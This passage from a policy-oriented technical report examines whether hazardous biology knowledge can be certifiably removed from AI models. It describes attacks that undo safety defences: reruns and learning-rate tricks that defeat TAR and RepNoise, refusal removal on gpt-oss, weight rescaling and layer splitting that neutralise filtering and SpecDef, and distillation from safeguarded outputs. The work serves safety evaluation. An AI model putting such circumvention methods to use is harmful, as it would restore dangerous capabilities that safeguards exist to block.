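Glarou and Jaggi also show that a test run before the attack can be misleading. Training software keeps running averages of recent changes to guide the next step. In one experiment with their smallest model, they let ordinary training and suppression share these averages. The model's prediction error on medicine then rose 23 times as much as with separate averages, so it seemed to have forgotten far more. But almost all the extra forgetting vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the knowledge was slightly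 easier to recover than with separate averages. An auditor who compared only the scores at release would have preferred the worse defence.

It is still unknown whether DETER would help with a frontier model and real biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi chose the best learning rate and schedule for the attacker and repeated the main attacks three times, but they trained only one model for each setting and tested only fine-tuning. Every model eventually reached the threshold. The DETER model did so after training on about 0.01% as many tokens as in its original training. In a longer attack, of about 16 million tokens, the DETER model remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model but ended level with the token-filtered one. Suppression's advantage over token filtering may therefore be temporary.

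### Developers' claims and outside tests

*C*(*M*) measures the resources needed for the least demanding attack, and a defence's developers are poorly placed to find that attack. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, is the best-documented example. Its developers tested 28 attacks and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated three of those attacks five times each on the released model, using the developers' own code and changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the order of the training examples.

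The developers had reported that two of these attacks left accuracy on WMDP biology near 25%, or chance, and that the other raised it to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts at each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score before unlearning. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, so the developers had not misreported them, but an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt takes effort *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected effort to succeed once is *c*/*p*. A defence that stops four attempts out of five therefore multiplies the expected effort by only five.

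Qi and colleagues then worked out why some attempts failed. TAR caused very large weight changes in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which probably damaged the model before it could recover the knowledge. Starting with smaller steps and shrinking them again later made the attack reliable. The attack then largely restored the score, even when the training text was biology that TAR was meant to preserve. This suggests that the hazardous knowledge was still in the weights and that TAR had mainly made training unstable.

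Attacking an earlier version of the model didn't even require fine-tuning. Putting the questions in Llama's usual chat format, and reading the whole reply for an answer, raised its score above 45%. The developers fixed this in the version that Qi and colleagues attacked, but that version often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% before TAR.

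The problem also affects RepNoise, a method for making refusals durable. RepNoise had seemed to withstand fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but the developers' code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, some runs at the higher learning rates made the model about as harmful as one without the defence.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds the same pattern across the field. Developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, many fail within dozens of steps, and the best last only a few hundred. Some of this gap arises because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. At 64 examples per step, as in several of the TAR attacks, 300 steps use 19,200 examples. But the difference in units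 can't explain the gap for TAR, whose developers also counted steps, or the attacks that succeeded with the developers' own settings.

A regulator should therefore treat a developer's figure as the most the defence might achieve, and pay outsiders to look for an attack that takes fewer resources. The same applies to filtering and DETER, because their inventors ran the attacks described above. I expect filtering to hold up better because it leaves less knowledge to find, but this still needs to be tested.

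#### Searching for the cheapest attack

TamperBench makes this search more systematic. For each of its nine attacks on 21 models, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

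Without the limit on lost ability, the search found versions that complied readily but knew much less. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on a general knowledge test. Such a model may comply with a request for help with a weapon but give incorrect chemistry.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted a defence called Booster to withstand a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Under this attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence adjusted this way. A certificate for open weights can rely only on the full-strength result.

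These experiments measure refusal. A high score shows that an attacker can make the model try to help, but not that the model knows enough to be useful. For a knowledge-removal certificate, the auditor should therefore switch off the refusals first, then measure what the model knows.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took this approach in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also asks whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI thus combined an absolute limit with a marginal-risk requirement, and didn't claim that recovery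 would require substantial resources.

Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. Then they trained it to search the web for answers to biology problems. The training data included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, material developed with biosecurity experts, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find.

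The effect of removing refusals was clearest on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the attack it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. An auditor who tested only the released version could have concluded that it had no relevant knowledge. The modified model still scored below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

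Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It was generally stronger than three leading open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but mostly by small margins. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

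In cybersecurity, extra training barely helped. The modified model stayed below o3, and without hints no model completed any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. The company released the model.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models to be dangerous. Doing so would probably have raised the public baseline and made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. A proper marginal-risk test would compare worst cases on both sides:

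max Score_K(*a*(*M*)) − max Score_K(*a*(*P*)) ≤ *d*,

where *P* covers every model already public, *a* covers the same attacks within the same budget, and *d* is the largest increase the regulator will accept.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues didn't train the model further on the filtered documents, a more important omission that makes gpt-oss look safer. They acknowledge that this might have helped more than reinforcement learning did. An auditor would want to test both reinforcement learning and further training on the filtered documents, which is close to the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran.

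It is also unclear whether OpenAI's filtering achieved much. After training to remove its refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same cuts to its biology data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if the missing data made so little difference, restoring it might not help an attacker much either. That would make this attack less worrying, but the model may have learned most of the biology anyway. Data filtering should therefore never count as proof of removal in a certificate.

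### When the public baseline moves

The models compared in OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* are now old. The study's web page lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, several generations after o3, among OpenAI's latest models. Even in 2025, o3 wasn't the most worrying model available, since Wallace and colleagues note that OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that open models lag only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. At that pace, open models would have caught up with ChatGPT Agent, announced in July 2025, by about the middle of 2026.

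The finding that gpt-oss added little was therefore relative to the open models available in August 2025. A developer making the same comparison today would use newer open models, such as Gemma 4, and the higher baseline would make a marginal-risk requirement easier to meet. A model that would have failed in 2025 could pass now without losing any hazardous knowledge. Marginal risk is thus a poor definition of knowledge removal, though it is a reasonable test for deciding whether to release a model.

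Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels even if no single release made a clear jump. If a regulator allowed each new model to score three points above the best public one, ten releases could raise the baseline by 30 points. An absolute limit like OpenAI's High threshold would prevent this until another developer released a model above it. The regulator would then have to choose between blocking models that add almost no danger and accepting a level of danger it had meant to prevent.

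## Can slow recovery be guaranteed, or only measured?

Every recovery figure given so far comes from an attack that somebody ran. If the fastest known attack on a model takes 500 training steps, the true minimum is at most 500, and further research can only lower this upper bound. A certificate needs a lower bound, meaning a proof that no attack in the family succeeds in fewer than, say, 10,000 steps. Failed attacks don't prove a lower bound, because the next one may work. Qi and colleagues made some of the failed attacks on TAR succeed just by changing the random seed.

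### Recovery time and certificates

Rosati and colleagues define both terms formally. In their definition, an attack *a* specifies which weights to train, which optimiser to use (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), how large the steps are and how to make any random choices. Let *M_t* be the model after *t* updates and *L*(*M_t*) its average error, or loss, on the attacker's dataset. The recovery time is

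*τ*(*M*, *a*) = the smallest *t* for which E[*L*(*M_t*)] ≤ *ε*,

where E is the average over the attack's random choices and *ε* is the loss that counts as recovery. If the attack never gets there, the recovery time is infinite. For a whole attack family *A*, the recovery time *τ_A*(*M*) is that of the fastest attack in it.

A certificate begins with something an auditor can measure before release, *γ*(*M*), and a rule *b* that converts the measurement into a number of updates. The rule has to satisfy

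*b*(*γ*(*M*)) ≤ *τ_A*(*M*)

for every model the certificate scheme covers. With such a rule, the auditor could measure a new model and know how long it would resist without attacking it at all. A bound of one update is worthless, since any model that hasn't already reached the threshold needs at least one.

A bound of 10,000 updates would supply the budget for a four-part certificate, but three details of its definition matter to a regulator. The bound is an average over random choices, so a lucky run could recover the knowledge in fewer updates. It counts memorising the attacker's dataset as recovery, even if the model can't answer new questions. It also excludes any changes the attacker makes to the weights before the count begins, so a certificate stated in dollars would have to add the cost of those changes.

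### Why measuring information is not enough

Mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, is an obvious candidate for *γ*, and Deeb and Roger used it to define removal. Rosati and colleagues consider two versions. The first measures how much the weights depend on a hazardous dataset, and it is zero if the developer leaves out the whole dataset and the rest of the training is independent of it. The second measures how much the model's internal representation of a question reveals about the answer. When it is zero, no decoder can do better than guessing from how common each answer is, which is a stricter condition than the failure of a linear probe.

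A perfect filter is not enough for a certificate, because zero information does not guarantee slow recovery. Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, and they don't all learn at the same speed. For example, a model with two weights, *u* and *v*, might multiply its input by *uv*. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then give identical outputs. A training step changes *u* in proportion to *v*, and *v* in proportion to *u*, so for small steps the change in the product is proportional to *u*² + *v*². This sum is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the same small learning rate moves the second model's output about 50 times as far.

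Language models have the same freedom. To decide which earlier tokens matter, a model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves every product unchanged, and therefore every reply. Mutual information stays the same too, because anyone can reverse the rewriting. The model's response to training is different, however, so a bound based only on mutual information can be no higher than the recovery time of the fastest version:

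*b*(*γ*(*M*)) ≤ min *τ*(*g*(*M*), *a*),

where the minimum covers every rewriting *g* that preserves the model's behaviour. This doesn't rule out a useful bound yet, because even the fastest version might be slow.

Rosati and colleagues rule it out with a model that has a single weight *w*. The input *x* is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the correct answer *y* equals *x*, and the model outputs *wx*. At release *w* is 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about *y*. The squared-error loss is

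½(*wx* − *y*)² = ½(*w* − 1)²,

because *y* = *x* and *x*² = 1. It starts at ½, and its slope at *w* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *w* from 0 to 1, where the loss is zero. The mutual information was zero and recovery took one update, so *b*(0) cannot exceed one for any attack family that includes this step. Filtering can produce exactly this model. If the harmless data train only a second, separate weight, *w* stays at 0 whatever that weight learns.

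The task is trivial because the input already contains the answer, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a rule for all models. This counterexample is less damaging to the clean-baseline requirement than to a fixed minimum number of recovery steps. A model that never saw the hazardous data is this same model, with *w* at 0, and it also learns the task in one step. The ratio of recovery steps to clean-baseline steps is therefore exactly 1. Zero information may still mean that an attacker has no head start, even though it doesn't guarantee slow recovery.

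Rosati and colleagues built a larger version on Pythia-160M, a small language model whose weights they froze. The task was to sort news stories by topic. They added a component that output nothing at release, so it carried no information about the task, and made fourteen copies that differed only in how strongly a fixed layer scaled the component's input. At full strength, the median run reached 70% accuracy after one update. At 2% strength it took 306 updates, and at 1.5% none of the five runs reached 70% within the 500-update limit. An auditor who tried only one learning rate would have passed the 1.5% copy, but an attacker could restore the original speed exactly by raising the learning rate by a factor of about 4,400.

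Information that remains in the weights doesn't determine recovery time either. In another of their constructions, a model trains on one hazardous example among many harmless ones, and the hazardous answer can always be read in full from the final weight. Later harmless updates weaken the hazardous example's effect on the model's output, so recovery can take longer if that example came early. In experiments on Pythia-160M with ordinary text, recovery tended to be faster when the target material came late in training, although the researchers didn't measure mutual information there. Two developers who trained on the same documents in a different order could therefore need different certificates.

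### Rescaling the filtered models

The most consequential test used the *Deep Ignorance* models, whose resistance to about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is the best evidence for data filtering. Rosati and colleagues multiplied the strictly filtered model's query weights by 8 and divided its key weights by 8, which takes a single pass over those weights and needs no data. They also slowed the unfiltered model by dividing its query weights by 24 and multiplying its key weights by 24.

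They then trained all the weights of each version on WMDP biology questions, with plain gradient descent at one learning rate. Each run made one pass over 1,172 questions, four at a time, for 293 updates. They kept another 100 questions for testing. They ran each attack three times, changing only the order of the questions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
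|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling erased the filtered model's resistance. The slowed unfiltered model took longer to reach 60% than the filtered one, even though nobody had removed anything from it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance measured in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments is an artifact of how the weights are written, and that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect".

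That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Accuracy on the training questions includes memorisation, and the held-out scores are less clear-cut. Rescaling narrowed the held-out gap from 14.7 points to 6. With 100 test questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, so the remaining gap could be noise or a real benefit of filtering. Without rescaling, the filtered model scored 45.3%, about what always choosing the longest answer would score, so it is also unclear how much biology it learned. Repeating the experiment on the stricter WMDP questions would be more informative.

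The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model. By the paper's own argument, a fair test would compare the fastest versions of the filtered and unfiltered models. If the unfiltered model also learns faster with its queries multiplied by 8, the gap could reopen.

They do limit their finding to these runs and this training budget, and note that other optimisers need a separate analysis. They also ran only 293 updates, far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original attacks. Part of the case for filtering doesn't depend on recovery speed. The filtered models scored no better than chance when tested without the answer options, and rescaling cannot change that because it preserves every output.

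Other attacks suggest that filtering still helps, though much less than the 10,000-step result implies. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to relearn WMDP biology at five learning rates. At the highest rate, the filtered model passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, compared with 23 for a model treated with RMU and 66 for one treated with TAR. At a third of that rate, the filtered model was still at 47.6% after 510 steps. The filtered and unlearned models had different base models, so the step counts are only roughly comparable.

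The rescaling experiment is therefore evidence against a way of measuring resistance more than against filtering. A fixed attack on the weights as released is a poor test, because a developer could slow an unfiltered model in the same way and pass without removing any knowledge. Searching over learning rates helps but may not be enough. When Rosati and colleagues used unlearning on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, rescaling cut the recovery time from 280 updates to 25, even though both attacks used the best of three learning rates. That was a single run, but it is a good reason for an auditor to include rewritings of the weights that take little compute in the attack family.

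### Slowing all training

If learning speed is the problem, a developer could try to control it directly. The February paper on convergence rates, by an overlapping team, starts from the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. On a sharply curved loss, large training steps overshoot and the model falls apart, so an attacker has to take small ones. For a well-behaved loss with maximum curvature *L*, a standard accelerated version of gradient descent gets within *ε* of the lowest loss after

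*k* ≥ √(2*Ld*²/*ε*) − 1

steps, where *d* is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal. Increasing *d* hasn't worked well, because a trained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. That leaves *L*. The formula isn't itself a lower bound, however. It gives a number of steps that is always enough for a given curvature, and an attack on a particular model may need fewer.

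The team's method, SpecDef, greatly increases how strongly a few layers amplify their inputs in certain directions (25 directions in each of five layers in the main experiments). It then adds a layer after each one to cancel the amplification, so the model's replies stay the same. The curvature becomes so high that any stable learning rate is too small to teach the model anything.

With a multiplier of 10,000, SpecDef made the model collapse at every learning rate tested, and the model's WMDP biology score never rose above chance. Ten earlier defences failed under the same search over learning rates. TAR, for example, held its model at 30.7% for 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but at ten times that rate the model passed 60% in 66 steps. Three optimisers designed to cope with difficult curvature also failed to overcome SpecDef at high multipliers.

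SpecDef blocks training on all subjects, so a hospital that downloaded the model couldn't fine-tune it on discharge notes. This removes one of the main reasons to publish weights. An attacker who knows SpecDef is there can also undo it easily. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can restore each original layer by combining the altered layer with the one that cancels it.

The paper proves that disguising the pairs wouldn't be enough. Suppose a layer amplifies some direction by 1,000,000. An attacker can replace it with three layers that each amplify by 100. The product is the same, so the model behaves as before, but no single layer is extreme and training works again. In general, if the largest amplification in a model with *n* layers is *m*, an attacker can reduce it to *m*^(1/*k*) by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers. The number of layers the attacker has to add grows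 linearly with *k*, while the defender has to increase *m* exponentially to force *k* up.

In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the defended model about four times as large to undo a multiplier of 100,000 and about ten times as large to undo one of 10 million. At the higher multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation would be a minor obstacle for an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget.

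Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, the result covers every method that resists fine-tuning by slowing convergence. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. SpecDef can offer safety, which is protection when nobody is trying to defeat it, such as when a customer's ordinary training would otherwise accidentally weaken a safeguard. It cannot offer security against a capable attacker, which is what a certificate about bioweapons claims.

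Restricting the slowdown to hazardous subjects would at least let the hospital train the model. The February paper left this to future work. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, from July 2026, addresses it. According to the mutual-information paper by Rosati and colleagues, the guarantees in this line of work hold under specified attack assumptions. A finite-sample guarantee normally accounts for the defender having seen only a limited number of examples of the hazardous subject. Even with a tight guarantee, a regulator would still have to check whether an attacker's documents resemble those examples and whether the attacker can rewrite the weights before training.

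### Blocking what the model learns from hazardous text

Another approach is to try to stop hazardous text from producing useful gradients without changing the overall learning speed. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* begins with a definition close to a certificate. A model passes if no attack in a stated class can raise its forbidden ability above one threshold while keeping its general usefulness above another. The developer must also preserve most of the original model's usefulness.

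The condition on the attacked model is too generous for a hazardous-knowledge certificate. It excludes attacks that teach the forbidden subject but destroy the model's other abilities, on the grounds that such a model may just have memorised the attacker's data. But an attacker who wants the hazardous knowledge may not care about those other abilities. The attack has worked if the model correctly answers new questions about the hazardous subject.

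Each unit in a model's layers computes a number and passes it through an activation function. In many models, this function is almost flat for sufficiently negative inputs, so changing the input there barely changes the output, and very little gradient gets through. Gradient sealing uses this property. The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on sample hazardous text to find the units whose activation inputs rise most. The developer then goes back to the original weights and trains the model so that hazardous text makes those inputs strongly negative. Additional training terms suppress hazardous answers and protect ordinary abilities.

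The theory covers a single small training step. If *η* is the step size, *G* is the size of the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden ability, and *ℓ* limits how fast the score can change as the weights move, then

gain in forbidden score ≤ *ηℓG* + a remainder of order *η*².

A certificate needs an upper limit on what an attack can achieve, and this inequality provides one. If every step could add at most 0.01 points, a gain of 30 points would take at least 3,000 steps. But the bound applies only at the released weights, and *G* may be larger after one step. The proof also assumes that the forbidden ability depends, to a first approximation, on a separate set of directions in the weights. Rescaling the weights changes the size of the gradient, as in the two-weight example, so a small *G* at release does not guarantee slow recovery for a rescaled copy.

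Preliminary experiments on TOFU are good evidence against ordinary unlearning, because low scores at release did not make the model hard to teach. A model that had never learned about 20 invented authors underwent unlearning on some facts about them and was then trained on other facts about the same authors. That training raised a score for how readily the model could reproduce the other facts from 0.032 to 0.257 when the unlearning method was RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 when it was NPO.

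The disposable copy also predicted fairly well where the later learning would happen, since the units that changed most in the copy tended to be those that changed most in the attack (correlation 0.617). Completely blocking the gradients through the top 10% of these units reduced what the model learned by 24%. This is evidence that the units matter, but about three quarters of the learning happened without them. The paper reports that full gradient sealing, tested on WMDP and TOFU, resists fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods. That result is still a measurement, not a guarantee, and an attacker with the weights could try to undo the seal by moving the units' inputs back up before training.

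*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a related defence that blocks harmful training examples inside the model. Its main stated assumption is that the protection can last if the model blocks all harmful data but fails once some examples get through and produce gradients. To test whether harmless training would weaken the defence, the researchers set it to let through 5% of harmful examples at the start. They also kept the protective component frozen, which someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to do.

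### What developers can guarantee at each access level

For a closed API, learning speed is irrelevant because customers can't train the model. Rosati and colleagues note that their results leave information-based limits on prompting intact, so mutual information could in principle support a certificate. If the model's replies to every permitted prompt carried no information about the flu answer, customers could extract nothing about it beyond what they had supplied. In practice nobody can establish this for a large model, because a decoder that finds nothing may be the wrong decoder. Even a developer who filters its data perfectly can prove only that the weights don't depend on the excluded documents, not that the remaining documents didn't teach the same facts. For now, a closed model can have only a measured result for stated kinds of prompt.

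A fine-tuning service is the most promising setting for a guarantee about training, because the provider controls most of the training process an attacker would use. The customer can't rescale the queries, merge layers or switch optimisers unless the provider allows it. Resistance that comes only from the way the weights are written gives no protection in a downloaded model, but it may work in a service that fixes the learning rate. It would also slow training for honest customers, unless the developer could confine it to hazardous subjects.

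The provider can therefore ask for a bound that covers only its own training procedure and step-size limits. But the customer still chooses the data, and none of these papers proves a useful bound for every dataset they could upload. Today, a provider can offer a test of the exact procedure it sells. This is better evidence than the same test on open weights because customers can't depart from the procedure. Amazon's Nova Forge loses much of this advantage because customers can write their own training procedure.

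Developers of open weights can publish the cost of the cheapest attack anyone has found, with the date, but no minimum has been proven. For methods that slow convergence, the February paper shows that an informed attacker can restore the original speed by modestly increasing the model's size. It suggests looking instead at traditional security tools, such as hardware that verifies what is running on it and encryption that permits only certain computations. These might eventually support real guarantees by restricting what people can do with the file they download, but the model would then no longer have open weights in the full sense.

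## What happens when access widens after the certificate is issued?

Suppose a developer certifies a model against prompting in January and publishes the weights in June. In July somebody fine-tunes the model on ten unrelated examples, as Łucki and colleagues did with RMU, and gets the flu answer. The January certificate is still correct because it covered only prompts, but it doesn't protect against what people can now do with the model.

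### When the developer widens access

A developer that adds a fine-tuning service or publishes weights knows about the change beforehand, so it can test the model first. Smaller changes also matter, such as letting customers see token probabilities or write the start of a reply. Running the model on a customer's own machines is easier to overlook, because a developer could agree to it without changing anything the public sees, even though the weights would then be on someone else's premises. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists this among five settings in which a developer has to protect its weights, along with training, research, internal use and the public API.

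To extend a certificate from prompting access to a fine-tuning service, an auditor has to run the training attacks. Reviewing the old results isn't enough, because models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds.

If a fine-tuning service turns out to be unsafe, the provider can close it and delete the tuned models, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Open weights therefore need the new certificate before release. A developer that fails the test may have no quick remedy. It can try another unlearning method in days, but data filtering, which has the best record against fine-tuning, requires retraining the model from scratch.

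### Theft and the RAND security levels

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can use the model as if the developer had published it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

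Models have already leaked. RAND cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and counts at least one of these leaks as the permanent loss of a frontier model.

A regulator needs to know which attackers a developer can keep out before it can judge how likely the model's weights are to be stolen. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

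| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, not on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
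| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it. The levels are only as reliable as the experts' judgment, and the experts agreed much less about the top two. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

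The latest evidence on the laboratories' security is a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

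Anthropic's own account weakens that objection. According to Faisal, the company wrote in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so this is consistent with a rating just below SL3. Anthropic also wrote that its competitors fall short of the standard needed.

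Weaker evidence points the same way. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Getting into a company's systems falls far short of copying terabytes of weights unnoticed, but it was a first step that didn't require a state's resources.

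RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard intended to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The design keeps the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, which suits a laboratory using a model for its own research but not a closed API, which customers have to reach over the internet. RAND likewise concluded that serving a model to customers at SL5 would need more research and development. A prompting certificate therefore applies to the kind of model that is hardest to protect from states.

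If the model is stolen, the developer may not know that the certificate has stopped being useful. RAND reports that most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. A rule requiring developers to certify again after a theft would therefore often take effect too late, and new tests wouldn't change the stolen copy.

### Approved customers and the unrestricted model

Li and colleagues propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved customers. This makes sense, especially in cybersecurity, where unlearning may hurt defenders as much as attackers, but it moves part of the risk from the model to the approval process. Suppose a provider approves 1,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the account or losing control of it. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one such incident in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.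 The provider can lower this probability by approving fewer people, watching their use closely and closing accounts quickly. A stolen account is also much less serious than a stolen model, because the provider still holds the weights.

Anthropic's Mythos is a recent example of restricted access, though under a different arrangement. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was limiting the model's release, hoping to prevent a wave of devastating cyberattacks. Some researchers doubted how much this would help, because smaller and openly available models may already do much of what Mythos can. If they are right, approving users one by one protects the public less than it appears to.

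The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies, who were outside the intended group, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights. A certificate for the public service with its filters on would have provided no evidence about what those contractors could obtain.

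Keeping an unrestricted model for approved customers also makes theft worse. A thief who reaches the developer's servers may find both the unlearned model and the original, and would naturally take the original, so it wouldn't matter how well the unlearned model resists training. Even a developer with no approved customers may keep the original as a backup, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around a security system. A certificate meant to remain useful after a theft should therefore state which other versions exist and how well the developer protects them. Data filtering avoids this problem if the developer never trains an unfiltered version.

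### Outputs as training data

Customers can also train a model they control on a closed model's replies, which is called distillation. They end up with an open model that has learned from the closed one, even though they never obtain the closed model's weights.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether open models could gain dangerous abilities from a closed model even when its safeguards work. They trained open models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers to requests that were harmless in themselves, then tested them on hazardous chemistry. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. For illustration, if the open model scored 20 and the unrestricted model scored 70, training would raise the open model's score to about 40. The effect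 was larger with more capable frontier models and more training data.

This is a serious problem for a service certificate, because an auditor could examine every reply and find nothing wrong. The effect on a model certificate is less clear, because the frontier model in the experiment was protected by classifiers and similar safeguards, which leave the knowledge in place. Unlearning might make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. But it might make little difference, since unlearning is supposed to preserve ordinary chemistry, and a very capable model's answers about ordinary chemistry may be enough for the open model to do the rest.

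A clean baseline *M*₀ could separate these possibilities. Let *N*(*M*) be an open model *N* after training on replies from *M*. The auditor would then check that

Score_K(*N*(*M*)) − Score_K(*N*(*M*₀))

stays small, with the same requests and amount of training for both. If the difference is small but both scores are high, the knowledge-removal certificate can be true while the service still helps attackers. The remedy would then have to be something other than more unlearning, such as limits on how much text one customer can collect.

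Companies already complain of very large-scale distillation. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The same month, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported a warning from the three American agencies that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

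These accusations suggest that providers struggle to limit how much text a determined organisation collects, although they concern capabilities in general and are not evidence that anyone has copied hazardous biology this way. RAND includes a cap on queries from the same credentials at SL3, but an organisation with many accounts can get around it. Thiergart and colleagues go further and count a sensitive model's outputs among the assets to protect. Protecting outputs is feasible if the model is used only inside a laboratory, but not if its outputs are the product.

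### Calculating the exposure from theft

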